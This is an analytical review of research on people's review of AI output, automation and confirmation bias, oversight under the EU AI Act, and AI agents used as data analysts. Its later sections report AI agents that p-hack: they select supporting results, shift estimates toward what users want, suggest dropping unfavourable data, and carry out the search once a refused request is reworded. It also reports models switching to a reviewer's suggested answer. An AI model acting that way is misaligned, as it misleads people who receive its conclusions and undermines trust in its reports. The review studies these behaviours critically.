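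This makes retries more useful and slows the damage. Accuracy rises to 88.0% with two tries and 88.4% with three, and falls back to about 80% only with ten. It still tends to 60% as the number of tries grows, because any wrong answer the AI sometimes gives will eventually turn up. The outsider's mistake also gets bigger. A match on the first try would justify 96% confidence, since the AI and the reviewer would rarely choose the same wrong answer, but approval after unlimited retries still justifies only 60%.

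Ding's results support the idea that mistakes vary more when more answers are possible. On competition mathematics problems, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 46% of its tries on average, compared with 89% on the multiple-choice questions. Often no single wrong answer stood out as the most common.

The furniture manager would benefit little from this. A forecast can contain any growth rate, but the manager wanted a recovery and would have accepted 3% as readily as 8%. When a reviewer judges only the overall message, the question effectively has two answers, which here are recovery and no recovery.

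### Requests that reveal the wanted answer

The retries considered so far did not reveal which answer the reviewer wanted, but the manager's last request did. Suppose that after such a request the AI switches to the reviewer's answer with probability *s*, whether or not that answer is right. Of every 100 outputs, 44 contradict the reviewer, and switching all of them would correct 12 and make 32 wrong. Accuracy after one leading retry is therefore 80% minus 20*s* percentage points, or *a* + *s*(*h* − *a*) in general.

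If the AI always gives way, a single leading retry brings accuracy down to 60%, the same as unlimited neutral retries. A neutral retry helps a reviewer who is right more than half the time, but a leading one helps only a reviewer who is more accurate than the AI. If the AI always gives way, such a reviewer could get the same accuracy by answering alone.

The T-shirt experiment by Cohen and Hage-Youssef gives a rough idea of *s*. If *s* is the rate at which each model switched to a suggested price close to its own, accuracy in the example would be 60 to 61% with Claude and 67 to 75% with GPT. Pricing is not a yes-or-no question, so these figures only illustrate how much one sentence can matter. The calculation also leaves out any real information in the reviewer's remark, which could improve the revised answer.

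### How long people check unwelcome results

The reviewer in the calculation always asks again after a mismatch and never after a match. People are less consistent, but *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992) reports the same imbalance. In one experiment, which Decision Science News recounts, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

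In another of their experiments, volunteers put saliva on a strip of paper that would supposedly reveal an enzyme deficiency. Some believed a change of colour meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the volunteers' only choice was when to stop looking. Those who took the unchanged strip as bad news waited longer before accepting the result.

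Some of this caution may be reasonable. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* points out that patients seek fewer second opinions after good news, but that dire diagnoses are often also rare. A patient may doubt such a diagnosis because it is improbable, not because it is unwelcome. Ditto and Lopez's volunteers could likewise have thought that a deficiency was unlikely. But even when the doubt is reasonable, people who repeat a test only after bad news will correct false alarms that arose by chance and keep the false reassurances.

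### Did physicists drift away from Millikan's value?

In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman described this habit among physicists measuring the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan had measured it by watching charged oil drops move between two metal plates, but his result was about 0.6% too low because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that later measurements crept upwards, each a little higher than the one before, until they reached the correct value. In his account, physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason why it was wrong, and those who got a number close to his did not look so hard.

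The published values do not show this slow climb. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects results from 1913 to 1951. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's 1917 value was 1.592 and the modern value is 1.602. X-ray experiments gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, so they passed the modern value within three years. Among the experiments that did not use oil drops, only two seem to have stayed close to Millikan's value, and one of those has a margin of error that includes the modern value.

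Oil-drop results did not gradually rise in the meantime either. In *The most probable 1930 values of the electron and related constants*, Millikan (1930) kept his 1917 figure, except for small corrections for the speed of light and a unit of electrical resistance. DavePhD, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, rejects Feynman's version and quotes a 1935 review that describes two rival values, Millikan's and the one from X-rays. By then, physicists had recognised the error in the viscosity of air. The history looks more like a dispute between two methods than a gradual move away from Millikan's value.

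Feynman's claim about the habit itself is better supported. In a 1929 review of the physical constants, Raymond Birge rejected the higher X-ray value from that period, partly because including it would make the average "suspiciously high". He combined Millikan's result with an X-ray result that agreed with it, but the value he rejected was more accurate.

Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes several cases, including one from 1915. Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, expecting a value of 1, and got 1.02. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, Samuel Barnett obtained 2.0 and 2.3 in independent experiments. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his work and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4, moving away from the correct value and towards the expected one.

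Jeng also reports a review of 21 psychology studies that compared about 140,000 human-recorded observations with machine records of the same events. About two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, whereas errors by unbiased observers would have split evenly. Since these were simple slips, the imbalance suggests that people correct them more often when the result looks wrong to them.

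Patterns across a whole field are harder to interpret. Measurements of the speed of light clustered around one value for years and then jumped to another, often well outside the earlier margins of error. *Not Normal* (2016) finds that physics measurements published close together in time tend to agree more than those published further apart, but that this is not true of the medical results it examined. Researchers' expectations could produce this pattern, but so could shared instruments and methods.

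Barnett's case avoids that difficulty, because the same person got a different answer after learning what others had found. The historian Peter Galison suspects that Einstein and de Haas corrected the experimental errors that pushed their value up and left alone those that pushed it down. Each correction would have been legitimate, and they would have stopped when the value looked right. An analyst who p-hacks uses the same stopping rule, and some physicists now guard against it by hiding the result from themselves until their analysis is complete.

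## Professionals who accept AI advice when it agrees with them

A judge, a loan officer or a school board usually gets one piece of AI advice on a case and decides once, whereas Barnett could go back to his laboratory and measure again. A prior belief can still shape the result, because the person chooses whether to follow the advice. Researchers have tested officials, recruiters, police officers and doctors for automation bias, which is blind deference to the advice, and for selective adherence, which is giving extra weight to advice that agrees with them. They have found little automation bias, and their evidence for selective adherence is weaker than it first appears.

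### A low score for a teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people played members of a school board. The board had hired three teachers for a trial year and had to let one go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The lowest score never went to the teacher with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had produced them.

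In the first experiment, 605 citizens chose which teacher to dismiss. The teacher with the lowest score was dismissed by 11.5% of participants when the scores came from an algorithm and 11.9% when they came from consultants. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Citizens are a reasonable group to test because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. The result is no evidence that people trust an algorithm more than a human expert, but it doesn't show good judgment either. Participants had read that the scores were 95% accurate, so if they believed this, most ignored the better source. The experiment also had no right answer to check their choices against.

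The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested the effect of stereotypes. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the Moroccan surname El Amrani instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed this teacher when the name was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice more readily when it matches a negative stereotype.

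The finding rests on about 80 people who followed the score. It is statistically significant only in a test for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042). A test for an effect in either direction gives p = 0.083. Most of the gap in dismissal rates between the two teachers also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. They dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in 12.9% of cases and the Dutch one in 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among participants who thought an algorithm had produced them. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, so algorithms may not reduce the bias, but the experiment offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to AI.

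Another problem is that the Moroccan surname always belonged to the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants might have dismissed El Amrani whatever the score was, which would be discrimination unrelated to how people use advice. Separating the two would require a group that saw the same teachers without scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also assumed that participants held the stereotype, without measuring whether they did.

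The third experiment repeated the second with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021. A few weeks earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused families of fraud, many of them of foreign descent. An algorithm that used nationality as a risk factor had helped pick out these families. This time the pattern reversed: 5.0% of the civil servants dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3% dismissed the Dutch one. They also followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than from consultants (8.6%).

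Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. A third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. They may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because a panel with links to the government had invited them. Either way, how much people use stereotypes when judging advice seems to depend heavily on the circumstances.

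### Tax officials and judges

Human review failed in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials checked by hand the claims that an algorithm had flagged, but the country's data protection authority later ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The officials may have believed the flags because they fitted a stereotype or because they came from a computer, but the families would have received the same demand for repayment either way.

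In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In a 2018 analysis of court records, summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Stevenson found that releases rose at first, but that the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score.

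These were real decisions with serious consequences, unlike those in invented scenarios. But the records don't show what a judge thought before seeing the score, and judges may have known things about a case that the score left out. Laboratory studies by Green and Chen make such extra knowledge a less likely explanation. They showed members of the public details of arrests and asked them to predict whether the defendant would reoffend. Participants followed the algorithm more closely when it predicted a high risk for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one, although they knew only what the researchers had shown them.

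### Recruiters and lenders who stated their preferences first

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, that measured people's preferences and included a group without advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a profitable loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well, using details such as age, education and income. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

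Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Some received advice from a fair model, some from a generic model, and some received none. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much that applicant had repaid. Before choosing, the professionals stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred.

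They made little use of the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model. They also followed the fair and generic models equally often, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

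Although this influence was weak, it changed whom the professionals chose. Without advice, they favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Those who said they preferred Germans, for example, chose Germans more often. This link between preference and choice was equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no model at all. If the professionals had followed advice mainly when it suited them, having advice should have strengthened the link.

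Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. A simpler explanation is that the advice may have shifted everyone slightly toward the model's choices without changing how much their own preferences influenced them. A recruiter who prefers Germans will then override the fair model more often when it recommends an Italian. That recruiter would have passed over the Italian without any AI, so the override shows a preference for Germans rather than a bias in how the recruiter treats advice.

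The experiment measured preferences for types of applicant, which differ slightly from prior beliefs about who would do better in a particular pair. Participants also saw a table of their stated preferences before choosing, which may have encouraged people in every group to stick to them. In later interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI recommendation.

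### Police officers and psychologists

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how professional experience affects trust in AI advice among 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places, sometimes with a one-sentence reason. The researchers knew from earlier interviews with police officers which place officers would expect to be right. For instance, cash machine robbers usually flee by motorway in fast cars.

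Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation fitted police experience. When it did not, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, though the effect of the explanations could be due to chance. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Officers rated even the unwelcome recommendations above the midpoint of 4. The researchers also showed officers the recommendation without first asking where they would go. One group saw no recommendation, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. The published results therefore don't show how many officers would have chosen the expected place without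 a recommendation.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students made an initial diagnosis of a written case, then received advice from a mock AI system on assessment and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind). They trusted the advice more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Participants who reported more expertise were more sceptical of advice that did not match.

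Experts' greater scepticism could be a fault or a strength. Someone who is usually right should be harder to talk out of a diagnosis, but people who claim expertise are not always right. The study also measured acceptance only by how likely participants said they were to take the advice, and no patient depended on their answers.

### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

Advice that agrees with an expert does the most harm when both are wrong, a situation researchers call false confirmation. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for it among pathologists in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Pathologists often estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample to help judge whether it contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

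The researchers asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate this share in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts saw the same images with an AI system's estimate beside each one. The estimates came from a real system that was very accurate on about half the images and less reliable on the others. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

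To study false confirmation, Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases where the expert's final estimate was more than five percentage points off. In these cases, the further the expert's first estimate was from the AI's figure, the further the final estimate was from it too, with each point of initial distance leaving 0.61 points on average. This need not be a bias, because an expert who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's figure will leave 61% of the gap, however large the gap is.

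In a second analysis, Rosbach and colleagues measured how much weight the experts' final estimates gave to the AI's figure and to their own first estimate. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of an expert's wrong first estimate and was wrong in the same direction, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's own had 0.25. When the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's and 0.47 for the expert's. The experts were also more confident when the AI's figure was close, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

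The analysis leaves out cases where the expert's final estimate was correct, which probably exaggerates the difference in weights. Suppose the true share is 30%, an expert first says 50% and the AI says 30%. The analysis drops the case if the expert adopts the AI's figure but includes it if the expert sticks to 50%. The comparison therefore omits experts who accepted good advice that contradicted them, but keeps those who accepted bad advice that agreed with them, because their final estimates were still wrong. On a simpler measure, which the same selection also affects, experts moved 55% of the way to the AI's figure when it was close and 49% when it was not.

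The countdown made the experts rely on the AI more, although the researchers had expected it to make them cling to their own beliefs. With the countdown, the experts moved 55% of the way to the AI's figure on average, compared with 49% without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may take over when people are short of time. *What's the Difference?* describes another experiment that fits this idea, in which people who had 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10.

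False confirmation can do damage even when nobody is biased, because even a perfectly rational doctor would become more confident when an AI agrees. In a study by Rosenbacke, summarised by Rosbach and colleagues, medical professionals assessed the risk of repeated ear infections with AI help. Almost none of them changed a wrong decision when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

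### Which experiments can tell the two biases apart

Many of these studies infer confirmation bias from how much more readily people accept advice that agrees with them. This measure can be badly misleading. *What's the Difference?* illustrates the problem. In it, 81 members of the public each read eight short descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. A recorded AI voice then confirmed or contradicted the choice, and they chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the cases where it agreed. It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical.

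The paper treats the gap between these two figures as strong evidence of confirmation bias, but an unbiased person would show a gap too, because people who are told they are right have little reason to change their answer. Someone who always followed the AI would show the largest possible gap, changing their answer every time it contradicted them and never when it agreed, so this measure would rate the most obedient user as the most attached to their own opinion.

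Overall accuracy can mislead too. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a manager would get 80 right by always deferring to the AI or by never deferring. The two strategies give different answers only on the 32 questions where the manager and the AI disagreed. Always deferring gives up 16 of the manager's own right answers, while never deferring rejects 16 right answers from the AI. An experiment can distinguish the two strategies only if it scores these two kinds of disagreement separately.

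Both managers would keep the 4 mistakes they share with the AI, a fifth of their 20 errors. In Rosenbacke's study the share was two-thirds, either because the doctors and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult or because the choice of cases made their mistakes overlap.

An experiment therefore needs a record of what people believed before they saw the advice, a known right answer, and a group that decides without advice. The table checks five of the experiments against these requirements.

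| Experiment | Belief recorded before the advice | Right answer known | Group without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | No, assumed from a stereotype | No | No |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Partly, as preferences for types of applicant | Yes | Yes |
| Selten and colleagues | No, inferred from interviews | No | Yes, but not in the analysis |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
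| *What's the Difference?* | Yes | No | No |

A better experiment would ask people for their view of each case, then randomize whether the advice agrees with them and whether it is correct. Another group would judge every case twice without advice, since people sometimes change their minds on a second look. Comparing AI advice with the same advice from a human, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did, would show whether it matters that the adviser is a machine.

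Automation bias is easier to isolate when people have no opinion of their own. In an emissions task set by Beck and colleagues, people let wrong figures stand, which selective adherence can hardly explain. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted their accuracy better than demographic factors did. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. Trust in machines may not be the whole explanation, though, since some of those who had to supply corrections may have been saving effort.

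Both biases are probably real but common in different settings. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that the classic evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automated tools every day and have learned to trust them. The scores and recommendations in these newer experiments were unfamiliar to participants. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on automation bias with modern AI in the workplace is still limited. Professionals may well defer more as they get used to accurate systems.

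For now, the Joint Research Centre's experiment gives the clearest evidence about professionals with views of their own. It suggests that they rely on AI too little, and that their preferences affect their decisions about as much with AI advice as without it. If so, AI advice neither gives people an excuse to be more biased nor makes them less so.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act depends on people like these professionals to protect the public from faulty AI. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include some that authorities use in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* how the Act divides responsibility for oversight. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under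 Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, argues in *Believing or doubting* that human oversight is a mere formality unless it offers a real alternative to the system's output.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one. Health Education England, a training body for the English health service, warns clinicians about automation bias, but also about accepting AI output uncritically when it agrees with their intuition and rejecting it without proper thought when it doesn't.

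The Act's narrower warning could make confirmation bias worse, though none of these experiments tested that. But after the scandal, the Dutch civil servants followed the algorithm less without treating the Moroccan-Dutch teacher more harshly, which hints that knowing about a specific failure may help people guard against it, at least while the memory is fresh.

### Do the findings undermine Article 14?

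The Joint Research Centre's experiment is the most serious challenge to Article 14. Its participants were experienced professionals who knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate and could override it freely, yet their choices still shifted towards men and Germans. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the experiment, accepts that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. It recommends clear rules on when to override, regular monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

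In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. In his view, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors blame front-line staff when an algorithm does harm. He proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

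Participants in the experiments on school boards and police officers were quite willing to go against the advice, but neither experiment had a right answer, so neither can show whether they overrode the right recommendations. Oversight only works if people do, so the results are limited as evidence against Green, or for Selten and colleagues' argument that officers' discretion can help to correct faulty recommendations.

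Weak reliance on AI can also help. The generic model strongly favoured men, but the professionals followed it so loosely that they diluted this preference. Letting the model decide alone would probably have led to more discrimination against women. Weak reliance also limited the benefit of the fair model. The findings therefore undermine the idea that a skilled and well-informed overseer is enough to prevent discrimination, but they don't show that removing the overseer would be better.

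Selective adherence is also hard to fit into the Act's division of responsibilities. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although some of its causes lie with the deployer. The problem is worse for prior beliefs, because a provider can change how a system presents its advice but cannot know what a particular official thinks about asylum seekers or young defendants.

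Enforcement would also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias often requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is frequently unknown. To prove selective adherence, a regulator would also need to know what the overseer believed beforehand. Suppose an official overrides 30% of an AI system's favourable recommendations for one group of applicants and 10% for another. The official may be following advice selectively, or may discriminate in the same way without any advice. Or the system may make more mistakes about the first group, which the official rightly corrects. A log of approvals and overrides would look the same in all three cases.

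## Asking AI analysts again until the result fits the hypothesis

A log of approvals records only the recommendations an official saw. An AI system that analyses data can leave a fuller record, with the code and result of every analysis it tried. Researchers can then compare the reported result with the available ones that were left out. This makes data analysis the best-documented example of the review loop, including its retries.

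Statisticians have long known about the human version, called p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the wanted statistically significant result, then reporting that one. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. This limits the risk of a false positive to 5% for a single test, but someone who runs 20 independent tests on effects that don't exist has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one significant result. If the effect must also be in the direction they want, the chance is still 40%.

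### The analyst's time no longer sets a limit

P-hacking used to be slow because a person had to write and run each new analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and choose one to report. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Meta has seen the effect among its own staff. The company tests product changes by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, and it has built an AI agent that helps employees fetch and interpret the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent. The model chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code computes every number in its reports, so the model cannot make arithmetic errors.

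This did not prevent p-hacking. In some sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some employees asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid reason to drop a date that kept a result from being significant. These requests occasionally succeeded.

A four-week test contains 22 different seven-day periods. If the change to the product does nothing, the chance that at least one period looks significant is between 19%, the figure for four separate weeks, and 68%, the figure for 22 independent tests, because overlapping periods share most of their data.

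Daley and colleagues show that the problem arises in ordinary work, without researchers setting it up. They don't report how common these requests were or how often the agent went along with them. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches of this kind.

### Three ways to reach a matching answer

A person can select among outputs, as the furniture manager did with four forecasts. A model can also run or choose analyses that give the result a person has said they want. Finally, the write-up can state a conclusion that doesn't follow from an otherwise sound analysis.

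These can happen together. At Meta, employees picked the favourable week and the agent suggested which days to drop. But the two problems need different checks. Comparing the conclusion with the tables will expose a write-up that departs from the numbers, but not selection, because a selected result can be correctly calculated and accurately described.

### Human teams given the same data

Even without p-hacking, one dataset can support several answers. In many-analyst studies, separate teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

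In a later study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams had to make many reasonable choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country or how many arrive.

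The teams had also stated their views on immigration policy, so researchers could check whether those views were related to the results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau, which found that the teams' prior views were associated with both their methods and their reported conclusions. Miao and colleagues compared 42 teams with a clear position for or against immigration. For a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two sides' estimates of the change in support for welfare differed by 2.8 percentage points on average.

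The association is weaker in the teams' final conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the third of teams most opposed to immigration with the middle third. The opposed teams' estimates were significantly negative slightly more often (28% versus 25%), but only 2 of 24 teams in each group judged the hypothesis supported. Teams with different politics may also have differed in training or discipline. With AI agents, researchers can vary only the stated belief.

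### Stating a belief and asking for support

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code (using Opus 4.7) and Codex (using GPT-5.5), two AI coding agents that write and run their own programs. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times for each version of the prompt, with no memory of earlier runs. In each run, it wrote a plan, fitted statistical models and stated a conclusion. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18.

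One version told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and favoured tougher immigration laws. Another told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

| Agent | Neutral prompt | Belief stated | Told to select supporting results |
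|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| **Codex** | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Both agents' average estimates stayed almost the same when a belief was stated, and the small rise in supportive verdicts could easily be due to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the belief did change the agents' methods, with Claude Code including more countries and Codex building more elaborate models. However, none of these individual changes was statistically detectable, so the evidence for this effect is also fairly weak.

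The instruction to select supporting results raised Claude Code's rate of support for the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, but its estimates barely changed. The share that was significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Even with the neutral prompt, its runs contained about ten significantly negative estimates on average, so it could change its verdict by selecting from estimates like these.

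Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support, for example at least four significantly negative estimates out of six. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of its 20 plans with the neutral prompt and in 8 with the instruction to select.

Based on the paper's own counts, missing rules seem to explain only a small part of the change. None of the 11 runs with a rule found support for the hypothesis under the neutral prompt, but at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule did under the instruction to select. Strict rules that required several significant estimates also became rarer, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. Claude Code therefore seems to have written easier rules or ignored the ones it had.

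Claude Code did roughly what the prompt asked, so whoever wrote the prompt would not be misled, but someone who received only the conclusion could be. Codex hardly responded to the prompt, which shows that AI analysts don't always comply. The results don't show that people would behave better, because nobody gave the 73 human teams a similar instruction.

### When a stated belief is enough

Miao and colleagues used the same immigration question and got a different result. Their agents, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, received a short statement of belief either for or against immigration and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, and could use all earlier results to decide what to try next. It then chose one of the 100 models as its final report.

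The two groups of agents reported clearly different effects, with a gap 72% as large as the one between human teams with opposing views. Agents with opposing beliefs also reported different effects of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance of gut bacteria on body weight. When the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real link with attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, compared with 0.020 in the real data. Much of the disagreement can therefore come from the analysis alone.

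The records of each run show that the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they tried further models, and diverged more when they chose which one to report. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs more often measured immigration by arrivals, which tended to give positive estimates. Agents with the opposite belief more often counted immigrants already in the country, which tended to give negative ones.

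In one pair of runs, both agents found a small negative association in a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for the hypothesis. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted it, and added controls for them. Either response is defensible, but together they repeat the pattern in the students Edwards and Smith studied, who looked harder for faults in arguments they disagreed with.

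Several differences between the studies could explain why belief mattered here but not for Alizadeh and colleagues. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which gives a larger contrast than comparing one belief with none. They also looked at the single result each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run. The studies also used different models.

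Having ten rounds may itself allow an agent's belief to affect the result. Before the agent has any results, it has nothing to select. Once it sees a result, it can accept it or try something else, and each round gives it another chance to do so. There was almost no gap in the first round, which fits this explanation, but neither experiment tested it by varying only the number of rounds.

Bertran and colleagues' results are closer to those of Alizadeh and colleagues. Bertran's team ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the one on red cards. Their prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, but switching from the most sceptical prompt to the one that encouraged p-hacking raised the share of supportive conclusions by 34 to 66 percentage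 points, depending on the dataset.

These experiments suggest that mentioning a belief once to an AI analyst is fairly low-risk if the system then runs a single analysis. Asking for supporting evidence is riskier, and letting the system revise its analysis many times with the belief in its context may be riskier too.

### Wishes that models refuse and wishes they grant

Users rarely ask openly for p-hacking. More often, they ask for help showing a particular result, which reveals the answer they want without asking the model to do anything improper. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested such requests in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, using invented data for which they knew the true answer.

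Allen and Peterson gave 14 models data on 50 hospitals over five years, during which some merged. They asked the models to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not. They had built price rises of 7 to 10% into the data for three of six departments and none for the others, an average of about 4.2% by the end. A simple but sound analysis gives about 2%, because the rises were gradual.

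The models that were most accurate with the neutral request often shifted their estimates most. When asked to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much smaller estimates than before. Allen and Peterson suggest that the skills that make a model a good analyst, such as seeing several ways to approach a problem and inferring what a request implies, may also make it easier to steer.

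This result may not conflict with that of Alizadeh and colleagues, whose agents' estimates barely moved. Allen and Peterson recorded the overall figure in each answer, which a model can change by highlighting a different analysis. They also counted a conclusion of no effect as an estimate of zero, so a model that ran the same analysis and changed only its verdict would appear to have changed its estimate. Their experiment shows that the answers moved away from the truth, but it can't fully separate a changed analysis from a changed write-up.

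Models refuse some requests. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies that found little or no effect. They varied how they described the research and how hard they pressed for a significant result. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the findings in *Reporting Under Pressure*.

With ordinary prompts, the agents' estimates were stable. When asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and described the request as scientific misconduct. But when a request presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically through different versions of the analysis and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater for studies whose design left the analyst more choices.

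*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites this experiment as part of the evidence that AI research systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. Balani and Panda's account of the experiment doesn't support this, because the agents resisted until someone phrased the request more acceptably.

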